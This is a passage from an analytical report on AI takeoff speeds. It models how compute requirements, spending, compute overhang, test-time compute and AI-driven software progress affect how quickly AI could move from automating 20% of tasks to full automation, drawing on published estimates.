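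The end of the one-off rise in the share therefore lengthens takeoff by about a third if algorithms keep improving at today's rate. Davidson expected a much larger slowdown, but the world's spending on AI chips is growing very fast. He had guessed that chip spending would grow about 22% a year once companies were trying as hard as they could, based on TSMC's revenue, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in the Second World War. Growth above 40% would have surprised him. His guess may still be right for later years, since AI chip production can temporarily grow faster than total chip production by taking over factory capacity from other chips.

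A large difference between early and late takeoffs appears only if spending levels off or algorithmic progress slows down along with compute.

### Whether algorithms slow down with compute

Whitfill and colleagues assume that they do. In their model, an AI system's time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, and efficiency improves at this rate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

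E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. The parameter λ (lambda) controls how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Because β is above zero, a fixed amount of computing power yields ever smaller percentage gains, so steady progress requires more and more computing power. In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as E, when both growth rates are measured in orders of magnitude per year.

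If experiments and training each keep the same share of a developer's computing power, time horizons grow at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the ratio between the two growth rates from OpenAI's record since 2018. They applied it to the company's spending plans up to 2030 and assumed that compute would keep growing afterwards at the 2029–2030 rate. This produced their estimated delays of four and seven years for month-long tasks.

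They also tested two of their assumptions. The first test counted researchers' work as well as experiments, which changed little. If OpenAI keeps increasing its staff 1.6-fold a year while the growth of its compute halves, time horizons grow about 45% more slowly instead of 50%, partly because training compute matters directly. The second test allowed for diminishing returns, with each tenfold increase in compute lengthening time horizons by less than the one before. Their comparison of models of different sizes gave weak evidence of this. With diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

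The historical record can't settle the question, because compute and time horizons both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 and nobody has seen what happens when one of them slows. METR, which introduced time horizons in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), expects limits on compute to slow progress only somewhat, since developers would put more money into improving algorithms. CSET had earlier judged that more efficient hardware and algorithms were unlikely to fully offset the slowdown. Both views fall between the last two columns of the table. Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI researchers could greatly speed up algorithmic progress even without more chips, a possibility that Whitfill and colleagues exclude by assumption.

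Developers who use a larger share of their chips for a single training run may slow algorithmic progress, because this leaves fewer chips for experiments. Rapidly increasing that share could still be enough to cross a small gap in effective compute, but algorithmic progress would eventually slow if the gap were large.

### Early and late takeoffs with current numbers

Suppose, for example, that the largest run stands at 10²⁹ effective FLOP at the end of 2026, the share stops rising at the end of 2029, and spending stops rising at the end of 2031. Suppose also that the gap is two orders of magnitude and that AI doesn't help with research.

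If the compute requirement is 10³², full automation arrives in mid-2029 and takeoff lasts 1.7 years, with effective compute growing at its current rate throughout takeoff. If the requirement is 10³⁶, full automation arrives around 2034 and takeoff lasts about three years. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, that requirement is met around 2039 and takeoff lasts about seven years. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, takeoff for the higher requirement lasts about five years, or almost ten if algorithmic progress slows.

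With the smaller gap and steady algorithmic progress, then, a requirement 10,000 times higher lengthens takeoff by little more than a year.

### If money surges when AI gets close

Investors who saw AI taking over a large part of the economy's work might pay for much more computing power than current trends suggest, as in Davidson's wake-up. They have already responded to smaller successes. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and by the third quarter it was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on computing, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A similar surge during a late takeoff could restore fast growth when the steady projections show it slowing, which would weaken the link between arrival date and takeoff speed.

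How much a surge in spending could do depends on how long takeoff lasts. A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so in a two-year takeoff extra money would mostly bid up the price of existing chips. Rental prices for AI chips had already risen about 30% by May 2026. The highest bidder could still train a larger model by taking a larger share of existing chips. In a seven-year takeoff, new factories would open in time to help. A surge therefore shortens long takeoffs more than short ones and brings early and late takeoffs closer together.

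Waiting times could also shrink. The first phase of xAI's Colossus data centre took 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, but considers it possible that a government crash programme, or AI and robots that speed up construction, would shorten the remaining waits.

Spending also has less room to surge than it did in 2022. If the world would spend at most $10 trillion a year, current spending is already within an order of magnitude of that ceiling. If spending reaches the ceiling before takeoff begins, a further surge would need faster economic growth to pay for it.

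## Computing power left over when advanced AI arrives

The chips that train an AI can also run it, and one copy needs only a tiny fraction of the computing power used in training, so a developer can start a great many copies the day a large training run ends. This is one form of compute overhang, meaning computing power available when a capability arrives, beyond what is needed to reach or run it. People also use the term for chips outside the training run that could make the next run larger, and for chips that exist before anyone knows how to build advanced AI with them. A lower compute requirement for full automation affects each of these differently.

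### Counting the copies

The number of copies that the training chips can run is:

copies = training FLOP / (seconds of training × FLOP per second to run one copy)

Davidson's best guesses are 10³⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running one AI that does the work of one person. If training lasts four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, the chips perform 10²⁹ FLOP per second. The same chips could then run 10¹³ (10 trillion) copies, more than a thousand for every person alive. These figures assume 2020 algorithms. Better algorithms don't change the number of copies as long as they reduce the FLOP needed for training and running by the same factor.

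With the same running cost and the same four months, lower requirements give far fewer copies.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Speed of the training chips (effective FLOP per second) | Copies | Copies on a tenth of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10²⁹ | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 10³² | 10²⁵ | 1 billion | 100 million |
| 10²⁸ | 10²¹ | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The last column accounts for a developer not using all its chips for AI research. The *Takeoff speeds report* works through the middle row with a tenth of the chips and calls its assumptions conservative. It assumes, very roughly, that 20,000 high-quality people work on AI algorithms. The copies would outnumber them 5,000 to one if the requirement were 10³², but there would be half as many copies as people if it were 10²⁸.

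In this calculation, a lower compute requirement leads to a smaller burst of research, which weakens the link between early arrival and fast takeoff. This also explains why Davidson gave 10²⁸ as the level below which AI might be too scarce to speed up research much.

The loss probably matters only near the bottom of the range. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a LessWrong post, assumes that 100 times as many copies of the same researcher produce only ten times as much research. Lowering the requirement from 10³² to 10²⁸ would then cut research output 100-fold, leaving it close to what people do already. Lowering it from 10³⁶ to 10³² would cut output by the same factor under this assumption, but a trillion researchers would already be short of chips for their experiments, so having fewer of them would matter less. *Takeoff speeds update* puts newer data into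 Davidson's model and lowers its estimate of the requirement to about 10³², which would still leave plenty of copies.

Takeoff, as Davidson measures it, ends at about the time these copies appear, so they mainly affect what happens afterwards. Takeoff itself depends on how many weaker systems developers can run along the way. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do 20% of tasks takes a hundredth as much computing power to run as AI that can do all of them. With a requirement of 10³⁶ and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the training run that reaches the 20% mark is 10,000 times smaller than the one that reaches full automation, but its chips can still run a hundredth as many copies. Partly capable AI is therefore plentiful throughout takeoff if the requirement is high, but may be scarce at first if it is low.

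### Relaxing the assumptions

The table assumes in every row that running one copy of the AI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. That is right only if the training requirement falls without the AI getting smaller. Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a model that needs ten times less compute to run needs 100 times less to train. If the requirement is lower entirely because the model is smaller, the number of copies falls much more slowly than the table implies.

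| Requirement (effective FLOP) | Copies, same running cost | Copies, smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 10³² | 1 billion | 100 billion |
| 10²⁸ | 100,000 | 1 billion |

The reason for the lower training requirement matters as much as its size. If AI turns out not to need training on month-long tasks, the automation gap narrows, but each copy still takes as much compute to run, so the number of copies the developer can run falls in full proportion to the requirement. If the model can instead be smaller, the gap stays about the same and the number of copies falls much less. Removing the long training tasks therefore shortens takeoff most by narrowing the gap, but it also reduces the supply of AI researchers most.

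The calculation also assumes that only the training chips run copies. This hardly matters if the training requirement is very high. If the training run used 30% of the world's chips for four months, as in Davidson's upper limit, the remaining chips could run only a little over twice as many copies as the training chips. The assumption makes an enormous difference if the requirement is low, because the training run would use a tiny share of the world's chips. An AI that took 10²⁸ FLOP to train could run only 100,000 copies on its own training chips. The world's 16 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 could run about 130 million copies, using Davidson's figure for the compute each copy needs and assuming that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed and that algorithms have improved a hundredfold since 2020.

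Running those 130 million copies would require chips that many companies now own and use for other work. If an AI could do any job, though, the owners would have a strong incentive to rent them out. A low compute requirement therefore weakens the burst of research much less than the first table suggests, provided that new users can get the chips quickly. Algorithmic gains in training also may not carry over fully to running the AI. Without the hundredfold gain, the world's chips could run about 1.3 million copies.

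Several other assumptions change every row by about the same factor, so they affect the number of copies but not the comparison between requirements:

- **Length of training.** According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, leading systems take about three months to train, which gives a third more copies than four months. If developers had shortened training to one month by using more chips at once, they could run four times as many.
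- **Work per copy.** Davidson guesses that one AI could do as much research as 60 people. He allows a factor of three for not needing sleep or leisure, two for better motivation and ten for thinking faster. The last factor reflects that one researcher with a thousand years to think wastes less effort than a thousand researchers with a year each. But his model also assumes a running cost of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ten times the figure used above, so the net effect is a factor of six.
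- **Cheaper running.** *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* points out that developers keep finding ways to run almost the same system, with almost the same performance, for less. They don't have to train it again, so the number of copies could grow soon after arrival.

Davidson made another version of the estimate for about 2035. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects that if full automation hasn't arrived by then, developers will have enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI of that time. His rough calculation starts from a training run of 10²⁹ physical FLOP and uses the model's size to work out how much compute each copy needs. Those systems couldn't yet do everything, which raises the question of whether their number could make up for the abilities they lack.

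### Using running time in place of training

An AI often does better if it works on a problem for longer or makes many attempts and submits the best one. Davidson cites an OpenAI experiment in which a model wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and then picked one. This improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, the larger model would take about 900 times as much computation to train as the small one, while 100 attempts by the small model use about three times as much computation as one attempt by the larger model.

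That trade-off is unusually favorable because checking a solution to a mathematics problem is easier than finding one. Much other work doesn't have this property. For example, generating a hundred drafts of a business plan helps only if someone can tell which is best.

Davidson thinks that using more computing power to run an AI could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, or possibly more. In one of his examples, full automation requires a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP and a developer has managed only 10³⁴. The training chips could then run 100 billion full-strength AIs. If the weaker AI needs 100 times as much computing power to do the same work, the developer still gets the output of 1 billion full-strength AIs. In a more pessimistic example, he supposes that an AI needs 100 times as much computing power when its training run was only ten times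 too small.

In both cases, a smaller training run reduces the number of copies the developer can run, because the developer has fewer chips and each unit of work takes more of them. The table shows how many orders of magnitude smaller the run can be if the developer needs the output of 100,000 people (several times the number of AI researchers today) or of 1 billion.

| Requirement (effective FLOP) | 100,000 people, 10 times the thinking per tenfold cut | 100,000 people, 100 times the thinking | 1 billion people, 10 times the thinking | 1 billion people, 100 times the thinking |
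|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 10³² | 2 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 10²⁸ | 0 | 0 | too few chips | too few chips |

The exchange helps most when the requirement is high, because only then are there copies to spare. Davidson found the same with his own model, where including the exchange brings full automation forward by about five years if the requirement is 10³⁶, more if it is higher and less if it is lower. The exchange therefore brings the possible arrival dates closer together. Without it, a requirement of 10³⁶ is four orders of magnitude further away than one of 10³². With it, the difference falls to two orders of magnitude if the aim is to automate research and the lower exchange rate applies.

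Replacing some training compute with longer thinking can also shorten takeoff. Suppose AI needs 10³² of training compute to do 20% of research tasks and 10³⁶ to do all of them. Longer thinking lowers the first requirement by two orders of magnitude and the second by four, because chips are more plentiful by the time developers approach the second. The gap between them therefore shrinks from four orders of magnitude to two. It shrinks by the same amount if full automation requires only 10³² and the initial gap is still four orders of magnitude. However, if thinking can replace at most three orders of magnitude of training compute, the gap for the higher requirement shrinks only to three, and takeoff stays longer when the requirement is high.

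Part of this range is probably no longer available. Davidson wrote before companies began selling reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Current AI therefore already has some of the gain from longer thinking, so a forecaster who estimates the compute requirement from current AI shouldn't subtract the full gain.

Using more computing power to run each AI can bring advanced AI earlier, but it also reduces the overhang. In an example from *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, developers could wait until 2030 and then run 10,000 AI researchers at once, or they could reach the same ability in 2029 by using 1,000 times as much computing power on each one, and run only ten. The earlier arrival would be gentler because ten researchers can't change much. Their number would then rise as developers trained larger models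 or found ways to run them with less computing power, instead of jumping from zero to 10,000.

### When computing power is waiting for an idea

The world may already have enough computing power for full automation and lack only the right method, whereas this report has so far assumed that developers get there by making training runs large enough. The training run for Grok 4 used 500 times as much computation as Cotra estimates a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. If someone found a way for machines to learn as efficiently as people, chips that take three months to do a run of Grok 4's size could train such an AI in about four hours. Even if machines needed a thousand times as much computation as a brain, the training run would be about the size of the largest recent ones.

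The four-hour estimate depends on splitting the training across many chips. If the AI had to go through its experience in order, as a child does, training would take much longer however many chips were available.

In this case, the arrival date depends on when someone has the idea, not on the compute requirement, so long as the requirement stays below what developers can afford. The later the idea comes, the more computing power is available to run the AIs. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each copy, the chips of late 2025 could run about 13 million brain-like AIs. If the idea came when there was 100 times as much computing power, about 1.3 billion could run. Later arrival would then go with faster takeoff, the opposite of the relationship in Davidson's simulations.

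His framework doesn't account for the discovery of such a missing idea. In terms of effective compute, the discovery would be an increase of many orders of magnitude in algorithmic efficiency, and developers would cross the automation gap all at once, however wide it was.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, predicts a future of this kind in *Foom and Doom* (2025). He expects language models to fall short and a more brain-like method to succeed. He thinks it would take very little further research to get from that method's first impressive results to AI far beyond human ability.

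The *Takeoff speeds report* discusses a 2018 objection to such views from Paul Christiano. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. Davidson agrees but thinks this shows only that progress will be continuous, since the slightly worse AI could come a year earlier or a second earlier. Even his simulations, which have no sudden jumps, often produce a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Under that definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. This happens in 74% of runs with a median requirement of 10³⁶, but in only 49% with a median of 10³¹.

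Davidson nevertheless finds the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing. He gives about a 6% chance to a jump around the human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Many past methods didn't work until enough computing power was available, and the first version of a new method would probably use compute inefficiently too. If early brain-like AI needed a million times as much computation as a brain, compute would still determine when it arrived.

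Takeoff length is measured from the point when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks, so a long takeoff could still end suddenly. Language models might reach 20% years before anyone finds the missing idea, and most of the remaining tasks might then be automated within a month. Someone who expects a sudden final step and someone who forecasts a ten-year takeoff could therefore both be right.

### Whether arriving earlier leaves less to spare

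In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argued that shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff because the compute overhang would be smaller. This seems to contradict Davidson's finding that early arrival and fast takeoff go together.

The two claims can both be true because they make different comparisons. Davidson compares worlds in which full automation is easier or harder to achieve, while Altman compares earlier and later arrival in a single world, where the difficulty is fixed. Full automation might turn out to be easy, so that it comes early and takeoff is fast, but takeoff might have been even faster if automation had come five years later.

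Developers can't choose how hard advanced AI is to build, so only Altman's comparison helps them decide whether to speed up or wait. But the answer depends on what makes advanced AI arrive sooner.

| What makes arrival earlier | Effect on computing power to spare | Other effects on takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| A lower requirement | Fewer copies on the training chips, more chips outside the run | The automation gap may be smaller |
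| Finding a missing idea sooner | Fewer chips waiting for it | None in particular |
| Faster progress in algorithms | Fewer chips in the world at arrival | Fewer algorithmic gains left to make |
| More spending on the largest run | Less room to enlarge the run | More algorithmic gains left to make |

Altman's claim is strongest if advanced AI depends on an idea no one has had yet, because delay would then only add chips. But companies have hurried partly by spending more on computation, and the claim is weakest in that case.

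In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an explosive takeoff starts when effective compute reaches a fixed threshold of 10³⁶. A developer that reaches it by spending more has therefore made less progress on chips or algorithms. That developer has less room to increase spending later, but more algorithmic improvements left to discover. Those are the gains that a large number of AI researchers could make fastest, since algorithmic work doesn't have to wait for factories.

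A bigger budget also means more AIs doing research. A budget 100 times larger buys 100 times as many chips and a model ten times larger, so the chips can run ten times as many copies of the model. The post assumes that ten times as many copies produce a little over three times as much research.

A test of this idea had developers use up their room for extra spending three times as fast before takeoff. The peak speed of takeoff rose from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year without the additional copies, and from 24 to 52 with them. If spending would have reached its ceiling before takeoff anyway, raising it earlier did not change the peak and only gave people more time to study capable models.

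The author chose several parameters arbitrarily and warns that the model could be wrong in important ways, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Raising spending growth in the Full Takeoff Model produced the same trend. Peak speed, however, is the speed at the fastest moment after AI can do more than about 90% of cognitive work, so it doesn't determine how long takeoff lasts. A takeoff could be slow for a long time and then very fast at the end.

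The post distinguishes its advice from its forecast much as the table does. It predicts a gentler takeoff if AI arrives early because it took less training, since there would be fewer copies of the AI. It also predicts that spending more to get AI sooner would make takeoff faster.

A reader replied that the post underestimates the benefit of spending quickly because it treats the room for larger training runs as fixed, when that room doubles every couple of years as the world makes more AI chips. A developer that waits therefore has more chips to add at once when takeoff begins, as Altman argued. Early spending then slows takeoff if the extra chips would matter more than the undiscovered algorithms, and speeds it up if they would matter less. Another reply said that technical limits set the pace only if nobody controls development. A pause could leave more computing power idle and still be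 worthwhile if governments used the time to gain that control.

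## Whether AI-driven software progress breaks the link

A developer that can run millions of AI researchers at once can have them look for better algorithms, and better algorithms let the same chips do more research. This is the software feedback loop. One turn of it has four steps:

1. AI systems do AI research on chips the developer already has.
2. They find ways to get the same performance from less computation, so algorithmic efficiency rises.
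3. The same chips now do more research per day.
4. The next improvement is harder to find, because the easiest ones have gone.

Progress accelerates if the gain in step 3 outweighs the extra difficulty in step 4, and fades if it doesn't.

None of these steps needs a new chip factory. Late takeoffs are slow in the earlier examples because spending and chip supply grow more slowly by then, but that may not matter once AI does most AI research. The remaining time would then depend on the strength of the feedback loop, how much AI speeds up research at the start, and whether there are enough chips for experiments, and much less on how many orders of magnitude remain. If this is right, the full-automation requirement determines when the loop starts but not how fast it runs, and a takeoff in 2045 could be as short as one in 2029.

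### What r measures

The usual measure of the loop's strength is r, the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the research ever done in the field, so doubling it takes as much new work as has been done so far.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and needs one year to double the total research done so far. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice in that year, and the chips end up doing research four times as fast. The next doubling of total research requires twice as much new research, so it takes half a year, and the one after that takes a quarter of a year. If r is 0.5, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold, so the next doubling takes 1.4 years and the one after it takes two years. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, so at r = 1 every doubling takes the same time.

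With r = 2, the doubling times never add up to more than two years, so on paper efficiency becomes infinite by then. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, object that this formula puts no limit on how much research can be done in parallel. Given enough AI researchers, the formula predicts unlimited progress almost at once, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The value of r is therefore better evidence of whether progress accelerates than of how fast it can get.

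In 2023, Davidson's best guess for r was 1.25, with a range from 0.8 to 5. At 1.25, each doubling of cumulative research takes 84% as long as the last. At 0.8 it takes 15% longer, and at 5 it takes a sixteenth as long, so his range includes both a feedback loop that dies out and one that runs away within months.

### Estimates since 2023

If efficiency and research input both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the computation needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates by Erdil and colleagues (2024), Eth and Davidson (2025), and Davidson and Houlden (2025).

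| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software | none | 1–4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

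Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but they depend heavily on what counts as research input. For the estimates in the table, Ho and Whitfill counted published papers. This leaves out ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which came largely from computer vision. They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, giving computing power two-thirds of the weight. On that measure, input grows about 3.2-fold a year and efficiency about threefold, so r is about 0.95, half their other figure for language models. This measure is also incomplete, because OpenAI uses ideas from academic researchers. If academic research grows more slowly than OpenAI's inputs, including it would raise r.

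Tadepalli measures input by staff alone, and his r would fall to 0.8 if he used the faster-growing measure. His r depends even more on the estimate of how fast efficiency grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 1.5-fold a year for the first stage of training at small scale to tenfold a year for every part of training. At tenfold, Tadepalli's r would be 2.7.

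### Two requirements under the same loop

Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁹ effective FLOP and grows tenfold a year, without any AI-driven software progress. If full automation requires 10³³ effective FLOP and the automation gap is three orders of magnitude, full automation arrives in year 4 after a three-year takeoff. If it requires 10³⁸ and the gap is five orders of magnitude, it arrives in year 9 after a five-year takeoff. The gap widens with the requirement about as much here as in Davidson's guesses.

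Now suppose AI research is so much easier to automate than other work that AI takes it over completely at the 20% mark. Algorithms immediately start improving ten times as fast as they do now, or 4.8 orders of magnitude a year, and the supply of chips stops growing. From then on:

growth rate of efficiency = starting rate × (efficiency gained since the start)^(1 − 1/r)

Writing k for 1 − 1/r, the time needed to cross N orders of magnitude is:

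years = (1 − 10^(−k × N)) / (2.3 × 4.8 × k)

When r is exactly 1, the time is simply N / 4.8 years.

| r | Takeoff, requirement 10³³ | Takeoff, requirement 10³⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 1 | 7.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 1.25 | 4.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 2.2 months |

At Davidson's best guess of 1.25, a compute requirement 100,000 times higher delays full automation by three years but lengthens takeoff by less than a month. The link almost disappears because the loop crosses each order of magnitude faster than the last, so the extra two take hardly any time.

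But if r is 0.8, the link is stronger than it was without the loop. Each order of magnitude takes longer than the last, so the wider gap more than triples the length of takeoff. A growing supply of chips would shorten both takeoffs, the longer one by more, but the requirement would still matter a great deal. The loop can therefore break the link only if r is above 1, and the estimates leave that in doubt.

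Whether the link breaks also depends on when the loop starts. Suppose r is 1.25 but AI takes over research only when the largest run is two orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Those last two orders of magnitude then take 3.3 months in both worlds, but developers first spend one year crossing the rest of the narrower gap or three years crossing the rest of the wider one. Takeoff lasts 1.3 years with the lower requirement and 3.3 years with the higher, the same two-year difference as without the loop. Help from partly capable AI would shorten the earlier, slower period in both worlds. Davidson's view that AI may already do 40% or more of research tasks at the 20% mark falls somewhere between the two cases.

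The loop itself might also differ between the two worlds. In the world with the higher requirement, it starts later, when there are more chips, so developers can run more AI researchers and more experiments. This makes the loop faster at the start, which works against the usual link between a higher requirement and a longer takeoff. But people will also have found more of the possible algorithmic improvements by then. With GATE's default limit on algorithmic efficiency, 10,000 times its 2025 level, the loop could nearly cross a gap of three orders of magnitude on existing chips, but not a gap of five. Developers would have to cross the rest with larger training runs, so takeoff would again be longer when the requirement is high.

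### More researchers and better researchers

The calculation assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles the amount of research, however capable they are. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates efficiency, which is how much work a chip does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can perform at all. Research accelerates on a fixed supply of chips only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, developers spread the same chips over more tasks and the total supply of AI work doesn't grow.

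He measures capability using METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Drawing on earlier work, he attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then uses the time skilled people take on METR's 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs a person. Together, these estimates imply that each doubling of cumulative research cuts the human share of research about 2.5-fold, for example from 50% to 20%. Because the tasks depend on one another, this raises the maximum research output of people working with unlimited AI about 11-fold, which is more than the twofold rise needed to keep the loop going.

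Capability therefore has a margin, and efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random, both conditions held in 49% of draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

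The automation gap could also become relevant again through capability. If the remaining research tasks need far more effective compute than the ones AI can already do, each improvement in algorithms will automate a smaller share of the work. In his central estimate, capability growth would have to fall to about a third of its expected rate before capability, rather than efficiency, limited the speed of progress. That is a comfortable margin if long research tasks resemble METR's, which have clear goals that a program or a person can score, but some research tasks, such as deciding what a laboratory should work on next year, are not like that.

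AI could also become excellent at improving algorithms without becoming good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow ability from broad ability, and expect narrow ability to accelerate first, in work such as programming and mathematics where answers are easy to check. Full automation requires broad ability. If jobs such as negotiating need data that better algorithms can't replace, AI could keep improving algorithms for years without completing the takeoff.

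Even narrow acceleration can stall. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't. AI can then at most halve the total cost, however much it improves the first process. Similarly, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until AI has used up the improvements it is good at finding. A spurt might close a gap of one or two orders of magnitude, but most of a wide gap would remain.

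### Experiments need computing power

A more serious problem for the loop is that researchers have to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the chips that a thousand human researchers used can't run a thousand times as many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If experiments limit progress, chips still determine how fast algorithms improve even after AI has replaced every human researcher.

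Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power. They used data on staff numbers, wages, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If one input can easily replace the other, companies should buy much more computing power per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution measures how strong this response is. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and when it is zero, it can't at all.

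The simpler model gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means that companies use about six times as much computing power per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing power. The other model, which assumes that researchers have to run experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models differ because computing power became much cheaper over the decade, but training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Whether labour seems able to replace experiments therefore depends on whether an experiment means a fixed amount of computation or a fixed fraction of the largest run.

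We can't tell from these data which is right. There are only 27 observations, many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and similar sources, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. If the real ratio changed much over the decade, the result for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

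The answer matters because it changes what the loop needs in order to accelerate on fixed chips.

| How well AI work can replace experiments | What acceleration requires |
|---|---|
| Well (elasticity above 1) | r above 1 |
| Partly (elasticity of exactly 1) | r multiplied by labour's share of research spending above 1 |
| Poorly (elasticity below 1) | Each discovery makes the next one easier to find |

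Ho and Whitfill put labour's share at about a third, so in the middle case r would have to be above 3. Multiplied by that share, their estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to about 0.6, and all their other central estimates are also below 1. In the bottom row, even a fixed human staff would make faster and faster progress, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

If experiments are the bottleneck, the loop strengthens the link between early arrival and fast takeoff, because software progress may start fast even if it can't accelerate. Suppose, in the earlier example with r = 1.25, that experiments hold research at ten times its present level however many AI researchers there are. On fixed chips, the first order of magnitude then takes seven months and the second almost four more years. Reaching the third would take 28 years in total, though in practice developers would get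 most of that gain from new chips long before then. A low requirement with a narrow gap could therefore still mean a takeoff of about a year, while a high requirement with a wide gap would leave developers waiting for hardware.

Defenders of the loop reply that good researchers need fewer experiments because they choose more carefully which ideas to test and learn more from small runs. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, a researcher who can predict frontier results from runs a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. A fixed advantage like this raises the level of research but doesn't change whether it can keep accelerating. If AI systems kept getting better at learning from small runs, though, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips.

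Small runs are less helpful if the best improvements work only at large scale. The evidence on this goes against the loop so far, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of language-model training was about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a simple formula:

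capability = training compute × the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute

Once algorithm quality exceeds training compute, further improvement has no effect until developers build a larger computer. But developers may have found algorithms for large runs because they expected to keep making their runs larger. If so, this limit may be weaker for AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips, who would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make better use of it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

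Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly, for example by giving research teams random amounts of compute and comparing what they discover. That would be far better evidence than what companies report. But testing whether a discovery works at frontier scale still requires a frontier-sized run, which someone has to pay for.

### How much AI speeds up AI research so far

The loop's strength also depends on how much more research a slightly better AI makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that one extra point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If that increase comes from better algorithms alone and r is about 1, it requires about 15% more cumulative research. The loop can therefore sustain an acceleration only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more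 productive.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster overall. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

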